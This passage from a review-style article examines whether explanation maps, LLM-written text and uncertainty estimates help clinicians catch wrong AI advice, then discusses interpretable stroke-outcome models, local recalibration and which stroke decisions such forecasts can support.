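A hospital can't select the favourable cases in advance because it would need to know which advice was wrong. The comparisons under wrong advice mainly show that maps offset the harm from text. They don't establish that clinicians catch more errors with a map alone than with no explanation, which a stroke unit would need to know before adding maps to its forecasts. Some of the differences disappeared after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, but the benefit of combining text and maps in the favourable cases remained.

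Participants liked the text best and ranked the maps last, slightly below no explanation. They also thought the system with maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both gave advice from the same network. A hospital that let its doctors choose might well have ended up with the text, which misled them most.

### Better averages and worse mistakes

Text had a similar effect on people without medical training. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 lay people to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Each participant saw 12 photographs, and the AI was wrong about two of them.

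The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four displays. The first showed only the prediction and the model's confidence. The other three each added either a Grad-CAM map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model. The table shows how much the AI changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
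| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With Grad-CAM map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

An explanation that helped people recognise errors would increase the gain when the AI was right (left column) and reduce the loss when it was wrong (right column). Here, the displays that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, which suggests that they simply made people follow the AI more. In both columns, results with the map differed by less than one point from those with the prediction alone.

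Written explanations nevertheless gave the largest average gain in accuracy, because ten of the 12 predictions were right. The gain was 7.7 points, calculated as (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12, compared with 4.8 for the bare prediction. If the model had been right only half the time and people had followed it just as readily, written explanations would have lowered accuracy by 3.9 points and the bare prediction by 3.0. The display that looks best in one hospital could therefore do the most harm in another where the model is less accurate.

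The language model rarely invented features of the moles. In one case, the AI had mistaken an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and the text described the mole's two halves as not matching. The description was accurate, and asymmetry is a recognised warning sign of melanoma, so someone who checked only whether the feature was there would have found nothing wrong.

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, and report that they benefited from AI whether or not it was correct. This is encouraging but hard to compare with the lay results, because the physicians had a much harder task. They had to name a skin disease without a list of options, and got only 11.5% right on their own. If their accuracy was similarly low on the images that the AI got wrong, wrong advice could have lowered it by at most about 11 points. The lay participants started at nearly 70%, so their accuracy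 could fall much further. The researchers also say that the two studies aren't directly comparable, and they recruited 320 medical students to do the physicians' task for a fairer comparison of expertise.

Both lay people and physicians did worse with wrong advice if they saw it before making their own judgement. Someone who has already reached an answer can compare it with the AI's.

### Reasoning that readers can follow

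Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion about text explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 difficult cases with CT or MRI scans. One group worked alone, while the other three saw output from GPT-4, a language model several generations behind today's best. Of those three, one group saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, one saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and one saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

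Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to radiologists judging better when to follow or overrule GPT-4. The next table shows how often they followed it. The ranges cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations, and the figures for the list of diagnoses refer to the first one.

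| What the radiologist saw | GPT-4's accuracy | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists accepted far fewer of GPT-4's mistakes when it gave step-by-step reasoning than when it gave the list. But they followed wrong advice about 30% of the time with either step-by-step reasoning or a plain diagnosis. The reasoning's advantage over the plain diagnosis came from radiologists following correct advice more often and from GPT-4 being right more often when it wrote out its reasoning. The data therefore don't show that reading the reasoning helped radiologists catch errors they would have accepted from a plain diagnosis.

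The researchers tried to separate the effect of the format from that of GPT-4's accuracy in two ways. First, they adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, and the results still favoured step-by-step reasoning. Second, they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 had been consistently right or consistently wrong across formats, and step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. However, this restriction removed some of the cases in which the format could have made the most difference.

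Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists who see a ranked list of five possibilities may treat it as complete and stop looking for a sixth. A stroke display that lists age, NIHSS and the coloured parts of a scan might have the same effect on a neurologist, who could then forget to ask about dementia or whether the patient has help at home. This comparison is only a guess, because participants in the experiment did not forecast outcomes.

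One study, however, linked heatmaps, rather than text, to the most false diagnoses. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) showed chest X-rays with eight kinds of explanation to 33 people, most of them physicians and about 15% medical students. They report that 50% trusted false diagnoses across all the explanations. Boxes combined with a written report got the best ratings, but 32% of diagnoses with that combination were still false and 20% were partly false.

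This is weak evidence against heatmaps. Participants saw one correct and one wrong diagnosis for each kind of explanation, so the wrong diagnosis shown with a heatmap may have been a harder case than the others. The ratings are more informative. Participants found heatmaps harder to understand than a diagnosis without explanation (2.73 against 3.24 out of 5) and rated them low for speeding up diagnosis (2.06). People who can't understand a heatmap are unlikely to use it to find the model's mistakes.

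### Why people accept explained mistakes

One common account of over-reliance is that the mere presence of an explanation makes a system seem competent. The results for text fit this account. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, lay people followed correct AI advice more readily with text than with a map or similar images, most clearly when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor. The faster acceptance of boxes fits too, though this may also be because boxes are quicker to read than a second X-ray.

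Participants in *Fool Me Once?* thought less of the system when it gave them a map. To test whether people follow advice more just because it comes with an explanation, a study should include a dummy explanation, such as another patient's map. None of these experiments included one, so they can't separate the effect of having an explanation from the effect of what it shows.

Another possibility is that checking takes more time and effort than people are willing to spend. Roy and colleagues cite earlier research in which automation bias increased with the difficulty of checking. In *Fool Me Once?*, participants spent an average of 36.0 seconds per X-ray without an explanation, 39.6 with a map, and 43.1 with a map and text. But they took no longer when the explanation was faulty, so there is no sign that faults made them look more closely. Researchers would have to vary the time available or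 the difficulty of checking to test the role of effort directly.

People may also judge an explanation by whether it agrees with what they already expect. *Fool Me Once?* tested a similar idea by rating the explanations independently of the advice. When the advice was wrong, clinically sound explanations misled participants, while poor ones helped them notice the error. This is good evidence that an explanation's content matters, at least for maps. Jabbour's experiment is harder to reconcile with this finding, because clinicians accepted many of the predictions even though the biased heatmaps were clearly irrelevant.

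Differences in how the participants worked might explain this. In *Fool Me Once?*, the researchers asked participants after every X-ray how useful the explanation had been for deciding whether the AI was right, partly to make them engage with it. They also doubled the pay of the best-performing fifth. Clinicians on a ward aren't asked this question or paid such a bonus. If maps help readers notice errors only when someone prompts them to look, the result will overstate how much maps help in practice. Repeating the experiment with and without the prompt would test this.

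### What a reader needs to know already

An explanation exposed an error most reliably when the reader could check it against independent evidence. In the atelectasis case, the participant could see on the X-ray that the lung in the highlighted area hadn't collapsed. Readers need enough training to recognise a normal lung. They also need to know that colour in an odd place might show what the model actually based its prediction on, or they won't see it as a warning.

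Researchers who develop models already have that understanding and are looking for faults, whereas a doctor treating a patient is trying to reach a diagnosis and may take an odd map for a quirk of the software.

Readers found it much harder to detect a mistake when the explanation pointed to something real. The irregular mole was asymmetrical, and a lay person had no way to know that harmless moles can look like that. To reject the advice, they would have needed to know how often that feature leads to the suggested diagnosis, but the explanation showed only that the feature was present.

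Results from brain imaging fit this pattern. In the neurosurgeons' experiment with brain tumours, when surgeons and the model made the same mistake, the maps rarely led the surgeons to correct it. Both tumour grades produce visible abnormalities, so finding an abnormality in the coloured tissue did little to help surgeons determine the tumour's grade.

### When the answer isn't on the scan

Stroke clinicians reject bad advice when they can check it. Readers of diffusion scans overruled most false alarms from software that outlines infarcts, presumably because they could look at the tissue under each outline.

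A forecast of disability offers no such check. A wrong forecast that comes with colour on a real infarct is more like the irregular mole than the coloured collarbone, because the evidence is genuine and only the conclusion is wrong. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that experts should verify AI predictions against real outcomes instead of relying on explanations computed afterwards. A hospital can check stroke forecasts against the outcomes of earlier patients, but the current patient's outcome arrives too late to help.

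Experience may also protect neurologists from wrong predictions less than it protected the radiologists in Dratsch's study. A very experienced radiologist can read the mammogram and keep to that reading when the AI disagrees. The neurologists in Bern were experienced too, but they often disagreed with each other about the same patients. A neurologist who is that unsure of their own forecast has less reason to reject a wrong one from the model, and a sensible-looking map could persuade them to accept it. This is an inference from other tasks, and an experiment with neurologists might contradict it.

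In such an experiment, researchers could plant an error of known size, for example by adding 30 percentage points to the risk that a well-calibrated model gives. A planted error is needed because advice isn't necessarily wrong when the patient's outcome differs from the forecast. The researchers could then measure how far neurologists shift their own estimates towards the inflated figure with and without a map. The test should include errors from a fault that a map can show, such as a network trained to respond to a scanner artefact, and errors where the map colours the infarct as usual. Success with the first kind would be weak evidence of success with the second, which is probably more common.

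Teaching neurologists to distrust odd-looking maps would also lead them to reject some correct forecasts. In an invented example with 100 patients, a yes-or-no forecast is wrong for 28, the same error rate as the model's in Bern. Four of the 28 errors come from a technical fault and have maps with colour away from the infarct, while the other 24 have ordinary maps. Ten of the 72 correct forecasts also have colour away from the infarct, because the network has detected brain shrinkage or old damage that does affect recovery. A neurologist who reversed every forecast with an odd map would correct four errors and create ten. Reversing a random half of them would, on average, correct two and create five.

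The neurologist can better judge whether the model is wrong by using information that the model didn't have. Suppose the map colours an old scar, and the patient's records show that it came from a stroke eight years ago, after which the patient went back to work. By drawing attention to the scar, the map has given the neurologist a specific reason to think that the model misread the scan. But the neurologist must know the patient's history, know that the model lacked it, and have some idea of how much the scar raised the predicted risk, which most maps don't show. If hiding the scar would lower the predicted risk only from 70% to 66%, the old stroke is no reason to expect a recovery.

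## What tells a clinician more than a map does?

Other tools can supply some of the information a map leaves out. If a model's developers publish its weights, a neurologist can look up which inputs the forecast used and how much each one counted. An uncertainty estimate shows whether a forecast is less certain than most. A test on the hospital's own patients shows whether, among those given a 70% chance of an outcome, about 70% have it. Researchers disagree about whether such tools should replace explanation maps or supplement them.

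### The case against explanations, and a reply

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to deliver trust, transparency or protection from bias when a doctor is making a decision about an individual patient. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation instead, and caution against requiring explanations for clinical use.

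Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wants models that people can understand without a separate explanation. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the model's calculation completely could replace the model, so any explanation that can't replace it must be wrong somewhere. That claim is too strong for some maps, because a full class activation map adds up exactly to the score in networks with a single linear layer at the end. Rudin also objects that a map shows where the network found evidence but not how the network used that evidence, and this applies even to those maps. In one example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" highlight almost the same parts of the same photograph.

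The two critiques lead to different choices when a CNN has performed well in tests at several hospitals. Under Ghassemi's argument, doctors could use it without an explanation, whereas Rudin would first look for an interpretable model that performs as well. Rudin expects to find one, and calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables of meaningful variables. In a project on New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and the team gained more from interpreting the results and correcting the data than from the choice of algorithm. Stroke-outcome prediction seems to suit Rudin's approach, since clinical data alone usually predict outcomes about as well as clinical data and a scan together.

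Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, reply that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's calculation. Doctors rely on colleagues' explanations, which don't reproduce the process behind a judgement either. The paper's best evidence is an experiment by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions with maps than with the AI's predictions alone. With maps, they were also more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones.

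That result is more favourable to maps than those of most experiments with clinicians, and it shows that maps can help. But it is weak support for maps of stroke forecasts, because clinicians can't check those the way a radiologist can check a coloured area for a lesion.

The two sides agree more about what developers should do. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. Maps have also helped stroke researchers form hypotheses, such as the link between white matter hyperintensities and outcome. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, calls explanations a tool for oversight, not proof that a prediction is correct. If two methods highlight very different areas, it advises radiologists to consult the validation data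 and report the discrepancy to the vendor or the hospital's informatics team, rather than choose the map that fits their intuition.

Under a 2026 framework in the *American Journal of Roentgenology*, a useful explanation must be technically robust, suit its users and match the clinical task. On robustness, the framework cites a test in which radiologists did no worse with maps from a sham aneurysm detector, which found almost no aneurysms, than with maps from an accurate one. To match the task, it recommends marking a location when the doctor has to find something or plan a biopsy. Estimating a child's bone age depends on many findings at once, so there it instead recommends comparison images or examples of what would change the estimate.

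Predicting a stroke outcome is more like estimating bone age than guiding a biopsy, which suggests that a map is the wrong format for explaining the prediction. But comparison images may not be better. Sonographers who saw matching images of fetal heads improved little on average, and some got worse.

### From a coefficient to a patient's probability

In an interpretable stroke model, each clinical variable has a weight that a neurologist can compare with medical knowledge. *Deep transformation models for functional outcome prediction after acute ischemic stroke* (Herzog, Kook and colleagues, 2022) reported such weights for the 407 Zurich patients. Disability before the stroke and NIHSS had the largest, as a neurologist would expect, and adding the scan changed the weights only slightly.

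*A prediction model for functional outcome following rescue therapy* goes further and prints its whole equation, so anyone can calculate a patient's risk. It covers patients who needed extra treatment during a thrombectomy. With p as the probability of an unfavourable outcome, the equation has the form

ln(p/(1 − p)) = −3.739 + 0.0806 × NIHSS + four other terms

Each NIHSS point adds 0.0806 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^0.0806, or 1.084, the odds ratio. Five points add 0.403 and multiply the odds by 1.50. A patient with a 45% risk has odds of 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. If the NIHSS were five points higher and everything else the same, the odds would be 1.22 and the risk 55%. For a patient who already had a 90% risk, the same five points would raise it only to 93%. Because the same odds ratio changes the risk by different amounts in different patients, a neurologist has to start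 from the individual patient's risk to convert it to percentage points.

Age works the same way. *Validation and simplification of the MR PREDICTS @24H model for outcome prediction* tested a model that doctors can use a day after thrombectomy. Above age 65, each extra year multiplied the odds of a better outcome by about 0.94, so ten extra years multiply them by 0.94¹⁰, or 0.54. If a patient has a 60% chance of living independently (odds of 1.5), an otherwise identical patient ten years older has a 45% chance (odds of 0.81).

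These weights describe the model exactly, but each one shows only how a variable changes the forecast given the other variables in the model. It can't show what would happen if a treatment changed that variable. In *Early neurological improvement as a dynamic predictor for 90-day functional outcome*, a baseline NIHSS five points higher multiplied the odds of a good outcome by 0.41. In MR PREDICTS @24H, the odds ratio for baseline NIHSS was 1.00 per point, which means no effect. Initial stroke severity still matters, but the second model also includes the NIHSS at 24 hours, which already reflects most of what the baseline score could contribute.

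Short equations are also easier to check. A version of MR PREDICTS @24H with four variables (age, NIHSS at 24 hours, disability before the stroke and symptomatic bleeding in the brain) predicted independence with the same AUC (0.91) as the full nine-variable version. Rudin points out that if people mistype 1% of entries, more than half of forms with 130 items will contain an error. At the same rate, about 4% of forms with four items would contain one.

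### When the scan goes into a linear model

Raeisadigh and colleagues tried to extend this openness to MRI. A network already trained on other scans turned each patient's MRI into a long list of numbers. A standard statistical method shortened the list by combining numbers that vary together. The researchers added the clinical data and three measures of how much tissue had a very low ADC. A linear support vector machine then multiplied each input by a weight and added the results to separate favourable from unfavourable outcomes.

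Age, parts of the NIHSS from the day after the stroke, the amount of low-ADC tissue and several learned FLAIR features had some of the largest weights. A neurologist can judge whether the weight for age is sensible, but the learned features have no clinical names and nobody can say what they measure. The researchers mapped where one feature responded, but warned against treating the maps as evidence of cause. For example, a feature might help predict recovery by responding to old damage that is merely more common in frail patients. Treating that damage would then not improve their recovery.

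The published weights also seem to come from a separate linear model fitted to the uncompressed features. If so, they partly explain one model with another, which is what Rudin objects to. A support vector machine produces a score rather than a probability, so its weights don't convert into percentages the way odds ratios do.

The researchers report that their best combination had a significantly higher AUC than clinical data alone (p = 0.0078). They compared the two across eight test groups, and this is the smallest p-value possible with eight groups, so the combination did better in every one. But the eight training sets shared most of their patients, so the results weren't independent. The researchers had also tried many combinations.

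In a larger study, *Validating the Benefit of Combining Imaging and Clinical Data* (Abouyoussef et al., 2026) tested a combined model on more than 600 patients from several centres. The model only matched logistic regression (AUC 0.72) because its weights for imaging features were small compared with those for clinical ones. A clinician could see this from the weights but not from a map, which could look vivid when rescaled to the full range of colours even if imaging contributed little. The two models performed equally well but gave the same prediction for only 78% of the patients, so about one patient in five would get a different forecast depending on which model the hospital used.

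### How sure is the model about this patient?

A single network gives one probability and can't show how much it depends on the training run, but an ensemble can. Suppose five networks give one patient risks of 62%, 66%, 70%, 74% and 78%, and another patient risks of 40%, 55%, 70%, 90% and 95%. Both averages are 70%, but the second forecast depends much more on which network produced it. The Zurich model already uses five networks, so its developers could display the spread without training any more.

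The Zurich group averages the networks' log-odds rather than their probabilities so that the clinical weights stay readable. If the five models have weights for age of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, the ensemble has a weight of 0.5. If the group averaged probabilities instead, no single weight would describe the effect of age.

Repeated runs of one network can also produce a spread of predictions. In a Bayesian network, each weight has a range of plausible values, and the software draws new ones for every run. Monte Carlo dropout approximates this by switching off a random part of the network on each run. *Integrating uncertainty in deep neural networks for MRI based stroke analysis* (Herzog, Murina and colleagues, 2020) used a Bayesian CNN to diagnose stroke in 511 patients. Its predictions were more uncertain for the patients it misclassified, so a hospital could send uncertain cases to a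 doctor for review. Similarly, in the chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, the model's confidence identified errors better than its maps did.

Both results concern diagnosis. For outcome forecasts, Baazaoui and colleagues name the lack of patient-level uncertainty as a weakness of CNNs, but their abstract on 1,024 stroke patients reports no uncertainty estimates. Their network's AUC averaged 0.72 across test groups, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard deviation describes how stable the model's overall performance is, but a neurologist can't use it to identify which patients have unreliable forecasts.

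Uncertainty estimates can fail after a move to a new hospital or scanner, when they are most needed. All five networks in an ensemble learn from the same scans, so they can make the same errors. If a new scanner makes healthy tissue look slightly brighter, all five might misclassify it as injury, and their agreement would make the estimated uncertainty low.

Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, tested whether networks' uncertainty scores rise on unfamiliar images. They trained the networks on retinal scans from one collection and then added images from elsewhere. The table gives the chance that an unfamiliar image received a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

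| Unfamiliar images | Ensemble | Monte Carlo dropout | Wang's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans, same diseases | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Retinal scans, new diseases | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.90 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The ensemble usually detected chest X-rays as unfamiliar, but a hospital is unlikely to give one to an eye model. The ensemble did no better than chance at detecting eye diseases that were missing from its training data, and dropout usually assigned higher certainty to the unfamiliar scans than to the familiar ones.

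Wang's method adds a second network that tries to rebuild the image from the first network's internal features. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike the training data. The uncertainty is

σ = Σ ωⱼ|xⱼ − x̂ⱼ|

where xⱼ is the value of pixel j, x̂ⱼ is its reconstruction, and ωⱼ is the pixel's share of the influence on the prediction. Recognising a foreign image is easier than recognising a wrong prediction, however. On retinal scans, the method separated wrong from right predictions with an AUC of 0.79, against 0.76 for the ensemble.

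Because σ is a sum over inputs, it also shows which inputs the uncertainty comes from. For one man whom a lung cancer model wrongly classified as positive, the largest part came from the entry "smoker: yes". An oncologist said they needed to know how much he smoked. Likewise, if a stroke model's uncertainty came from a missing record of earlier disability, the clinician could call the family to ask about it. An image map that colours the infarct seldom suggests such a step.

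Clinicians still have to act on the uncertainty score. Wang and colleagues showed five medical experts nine images of blood cells, each with the model's prediction and its uncertainty. Six of the nine predictions were wrong, and the experts agreed with them in 12 of 30 responses (40%). The researchers conclude that uncertainty scores alone don't prevent over-reliance. That is fair, but nobody judged the images without scores, so the study can't show whether the scores reduced over-reliance. Three of the six wrong predictions also had low uncertainty, so experts who agreed with those weren't ignoring a warning.

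The experts then saw which parts of the cell had caused the uncertainty. Their confidence tended to rise when the prediction was correct and fall when it was wrong and uncertainty was high. The effect was mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty. Confidence rose in four of those responses, each time because the highlighted parts matched the expert's own doubts. A plausible-looking explanation can therefore make a wrong prediction more convincing, even when it explains why the model might be wrong.

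### Testing and correcting the model locally

A hospital can check a model's percentages by applying the model to its own past patients and comparing the average forecast with what happened. The table shows this comparison for MR PREDICTS, which uses information from before thrombectomy, and for the 24-hour version. The figures for MR PREDICTS come from *Prediction of Outcome and Endovascular Treatment Benefit* (Venema, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2021). All percentages are the share of patients with an mRS of 0–2 at three months.

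| Model and patients | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Original MR PREDICTS, six trials, thrombectomy group (633) | 39% | 54% |
| Original MR PREDICTS, six trials, control group (609) | 25% | 35% |
| Updated MR PREDICTS, Dutch registry (3,156) | 42.7% | 40.8% |
| MR PREDICTS @24H, registry and three trials (6,154) | 42.4% | 43.0% |
| Four-variable @24H version, patients treated 6–24 hours after onset (253) | 44.2% | 39.1% |

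The original model's predictions were much too pessimistic for the trial patients, who had less disability before their stroke, better backup blood supply to the brain and faster treatment than the patients in its training data. A doctor who quoted these predictions to the trial patients' families would have understated the chance of independence after thrombectomy by an average of 15 percentage points.

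The simplest correction, recalibration of the intercept, adds one constant to every patient's log-odds:

corrected log-odds = original log-odds + a

The log-odds of 39% are −0.45 and those of 54% are 0.16, so a is about 0.61, and adding it multiplies every patient's odds by 1.84. Software would fit the constant to all the individual forecasts, not just to their average. A patient with a predicted chance of 20% moves to 31%, and one with 70% moves to 81%. The patients stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. Venema and colleagues also refitted the weights and made the intercept adjustable, so that users can set it for conditions like those in the trials or in routine Dutch care.

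A map could not have revealed this error. If an image model were off by the same constant, correcting it would change the brightness of its Grad-CAM maps, through the factor p(1 − p), but not their pattern. A neurologist would see sensible maps beside forecasts that were consistently too pessimistic.

A model can be accurate on average but still make errors in a subgroup. The 24-hour model was almost exactly right on average across 6,154 patients, but its shorter version was about five points too optimistic for those treated late. Those patients were only 4% of the total, so they barely affected the average. A hospital that treats many late arrivals should test the model on them separately.

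Small hospitals will struggle to detect errors in the forecasts. If 40 of 100 patients do well, chance could shift that rate by almost ten percentage points in either direction, so a real error of five points might go unnoticed for years. Pooling data from several centres helps. In the congress talk that Nicholson summarised, Wegener pointed to the European MAGIC Consortium, which combines anonymised clinical data and stroke images to build and validate models. But a correction fitted to pooled data may be wrong for a particular hospital, so each one still has to compare the corrected forecasts with its own outcomes.

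### One forecast and its limits

Suppose a well-tested model gives a 78-year-old woman with dementia a 70% risk of an unfavourable outcome. The equation shows how much her age and NIHSS score contribute to that risk. The neurologist can also see that dementia isn't among the variables and so knows to adjust the forecast, but the equation doesn't show by how much.

If five separately trained networks all estimate a patient's risk at between 68% and 72%, the forecast doesn't depend much on the training run. But all five could still share an error learned from the same data.

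The hospital's records may show that about 70 of every 100 patients with this forecast did badly. Those patients had their strokes in earlier years, may have been scanned on a different machine, and may rarely have had dementia. The 70% figure would then be a reasonable starting point for a conversation with her family, but it can't show whether she is an exception. A map with all its colour on the skull would be a reason to have someone check the scan and the software, while colour on the infarct would leave the estimate at 70%.

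## Which stroke decisions can rest on an outcome prediction?

How accurate a forecast has to be, and which outcome it has to predict, depends on the decision. A 70% risk of an unfavourable outcome is a sensible reason to start looking for a place in a rehabilitation clinic, but a bad reason to turn off a ventilator. In order of increasing risk, the decisions are planning rehabilitation, counselling a family, choosing thrombectomy and limiting life-sustaining treatment.

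### Planning rehabilitation

A rehabilitation team needs to know how much help a patient will need, and with what. An mRS forecast covers only the amount of help. One patient at grade 3 may have a weak leg while another can't find words, and they need different therapists.

Errors here usually do little harm, because the team sees the patient every day and can change the plan. The team can also wait for a better-informed prediction, such as one from the 24-hour version of MR PREDICTS. An explanation map might draw attention to an old injury and prompt someone to ask how the patient was managing before the stroke.

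But a map leaves out much of what clinicians consider at this stage. Nicholson describes preliminary data on 50 patients from STOP-Stroke, a prospective study in which clinicians record their forecasts and reasons. Before imaging, the forecasts depended mainly on NIHSS, age and the time from first symptoms to arrival at hospital. Shortly before discharge, previous stroke also became important, as did frailty and cognitive decline, which a scan does not measure directly.

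Errors do more harm if a hospital uses the forecast to ration therapy. Patients predicted to recover poorly would get less therapy and recover less, so the forecast would seem correct.

### Counselling a family

To answer a family's questions, a neurologist needs a forecast that is well calibrated for the hospital's own patients and more detailed than "unfavourable". Of the 103 patients with unfavourable outcomes in the Bern study by Herzog and colleagues, 32 were at grade 3, 32 at grade 4 and 5 at grade 5, and 34 had died. If the same proportions held, a patient with a 70% risk of an unfavourable outcome would have a 22% chance of grade 3 and a 23% chance of death, which most families would see as very different outcomes.

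The Bern model gives a probability for each of the seven grades, so a neurologist could separate these possibilities, although both the model and the neurologists predicted exact grades less well than the two-way outcome. Wegener also pointed out, in the talk that Nicholson summarised, that a patient who dies of something unrelated to the stroke still gets the worst score, so an mRS forecast isn't purely a forecast of recovery from the stroke.

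An overly hopeful forecast may leave a family unprepared for years of care, and an overly bleak one may lead them to give up the patient's home or refuse treatment later on. An explanation map could help the neurologist notice something worth checking before speaking with the family. The map is unsuitable for showing to the family, who could easily mistake the coloured area for the part of the brain that the patient has lost.

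### Choosing thrombectomy

The decision about thrombectomy depends on what the procedure would change:

benefit = P(favourable outcome with thrombectomy) − P(favourable outcome without it)

Both probabilities have to refer to the same patient. A model trained only on treated patients, such as the Bern model, estimates only the first, because its training data has no examples of what happens when nobody attempts the procedure. Two invented patients show why the second probability matters.

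| Patient | Favourable with thrombectomy | Favourable without | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, large infarct | 25% | 8% | 17 points |
| B, small infarct | 75% | 66% | 9 points |

The model would give A a 25% chance of doing well and B a 75% chance. A doctor who treated only patients with at least an even chance would treat B and refuse A, although A has almost twice as much to gain. The model would also give 25% to a third patient whose chance is 25% with or without treatment, so its forecast can't distinguish A from someone who would gain nothing.

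Adding untreated patients to the training data doesn't solve the problem if doctors chose whom to treat. If they tended not to treat frail patients, the untreated group would do worse partly because of its frailty, and the model would attribute the whole difference to thrombectomy. Randomised trials avoid this because they assign the procedure at random.

The trial results for MR PREDICTS in the previous section show how different forecasting outcomes is from estimating the benefit of treatment. The original model's average forecasts were 15 points too low with thrombectomy and 10 points too low without it. Because these errors partly cancelled out, its average estimate of the benefit was only 5 points too low (14 against an observed 19).

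### The patients with large infarcts

Stroke medicine has real patients like A. Herzog and colleagues explain that doctors selected patients with small infarcts for thrombectomy because these patients tend to do well. A small infarct is a reason to expect a good outcome, but this doesn't show that patients with large infarcts benefit less from thrombectomy. According to *Endovascular thrombectomy in acute stroke with a large ischemic core*, about 20% of patients with a blockage in the internal carotid artery or the first segment of the middle cerebral artery have a large infarct, and their prognosis is generally poor. The earlier proof that thrombectomy works covered only small and moderate infarcts.

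Six randomised trials then tested thrombectomy in patients with large infarcts. *Current perspectives on endovascular therapy for large core ischemic stroke* reports better function with thrombectomy in five of them. The table compares thrombectomy with medical treatment alone at 90 days for four of those five, with 95% intervals. Figures above 1 favour thrombectomy. The TENSION figures are odds ratios, and the others are ratios of probabilities.

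| Trial | Independent (mRS 0–2) | Able to walk unaided (mRS 0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| RESCUE-Japan LIMIT | 1.79 (0.78–4.07) | 2.43 (1.35–4.37) |
| ANGEL-ASPECT | 2.62 (1.69–4.06) | 1.50 (1.17–1.91) |
| SELECT2 | 2.97 (1.60–5.51) | 2.06 (1.43–2.96) |
| TENSION | 7.16 (2.12–24.21) | 2.84 (1.48–5.47) |

Suppose that 7 in 100 of these patients become independent without thrombectomy. If thrombectomy roughly triples that number, as in SELECT2, about 21 would. A well-calibrated model trained on treated patients would still give them an average 79% risk of not becoming independent. If it predicted an unfavourable outcome for all of them, it would be right about four times in five. But if doctors withheld thrombectomy because of those predictions, about 14 fewer patients in every 100 would become independent.

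US guidelines have changed accordingly. They grade the extent of injury with ASPECTS, a CT score that starts at 10 and drops by one point for each of ten brain regions that looks injured. The *2026 Guideline for the Early Management of Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Prabhakaran, Gonzalez and Zachrison, 2026) strongly recommends thrombectomy within six hours for suitable patients who score 3 to 10, according to Endovascular Today's *New AHA/ASA Stroke Guideline and the Practical Impact for Neurointerventionalists*. For scores of 0 to 2, Guideline Central's *AHA/ASA Early Management of Acute Ischemic Stroke 2026* (2026) gives a weaker recommendation, limited to selected patients under 80 who had little or no disability before the stroke.

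An explanation map could do harm in these cases. It would probably colour the large infarct, correctly showing why the forecast is poor, but a hurried doctor could take that as a reason not to treat. A patient wrongly denied thrombectomy loses the chance to benefit within hours, while performing it without benefit exposes the patient to risks such as bleeding. A tool that reliably estimated the benefit of treatment would be more useful than a forecast, particularly since the neurologists in the Zurich group's follow-up study overestimated the benefit of reopening the artery.

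### Why a coloured region is not a target

Doctors also can't tell from a map whether treating a region would help. Covering part of a scan, as occlusion does, changes the image but not the patient's brain. To find out, researchers have to treat the region in some patients and not in others.

A region coloured on the explanation map may not be a cause of the patient's outcome. For example, the map may colour the frontal lobes because the model uses them as a proxy for age, which treatment cannot change. Colour on the infarct does mark a cause of the disability, but that tissue is already dead. Thrombectomy aims to save the threatened tissue around the infarct, which the map may not colour.

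An outcome prediction may not even depend on the best treatment target. Every patient in the Bern study had a blockage in the same segment of the same artery, so the blockage couldn't help a network distinguish patients who would do well from those who would do badly. Even on a scan that showed the artery, there would be no reason for a faithful map to colour the clot, which is what the specialist removes.

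### Limiting life-sustaining treatment

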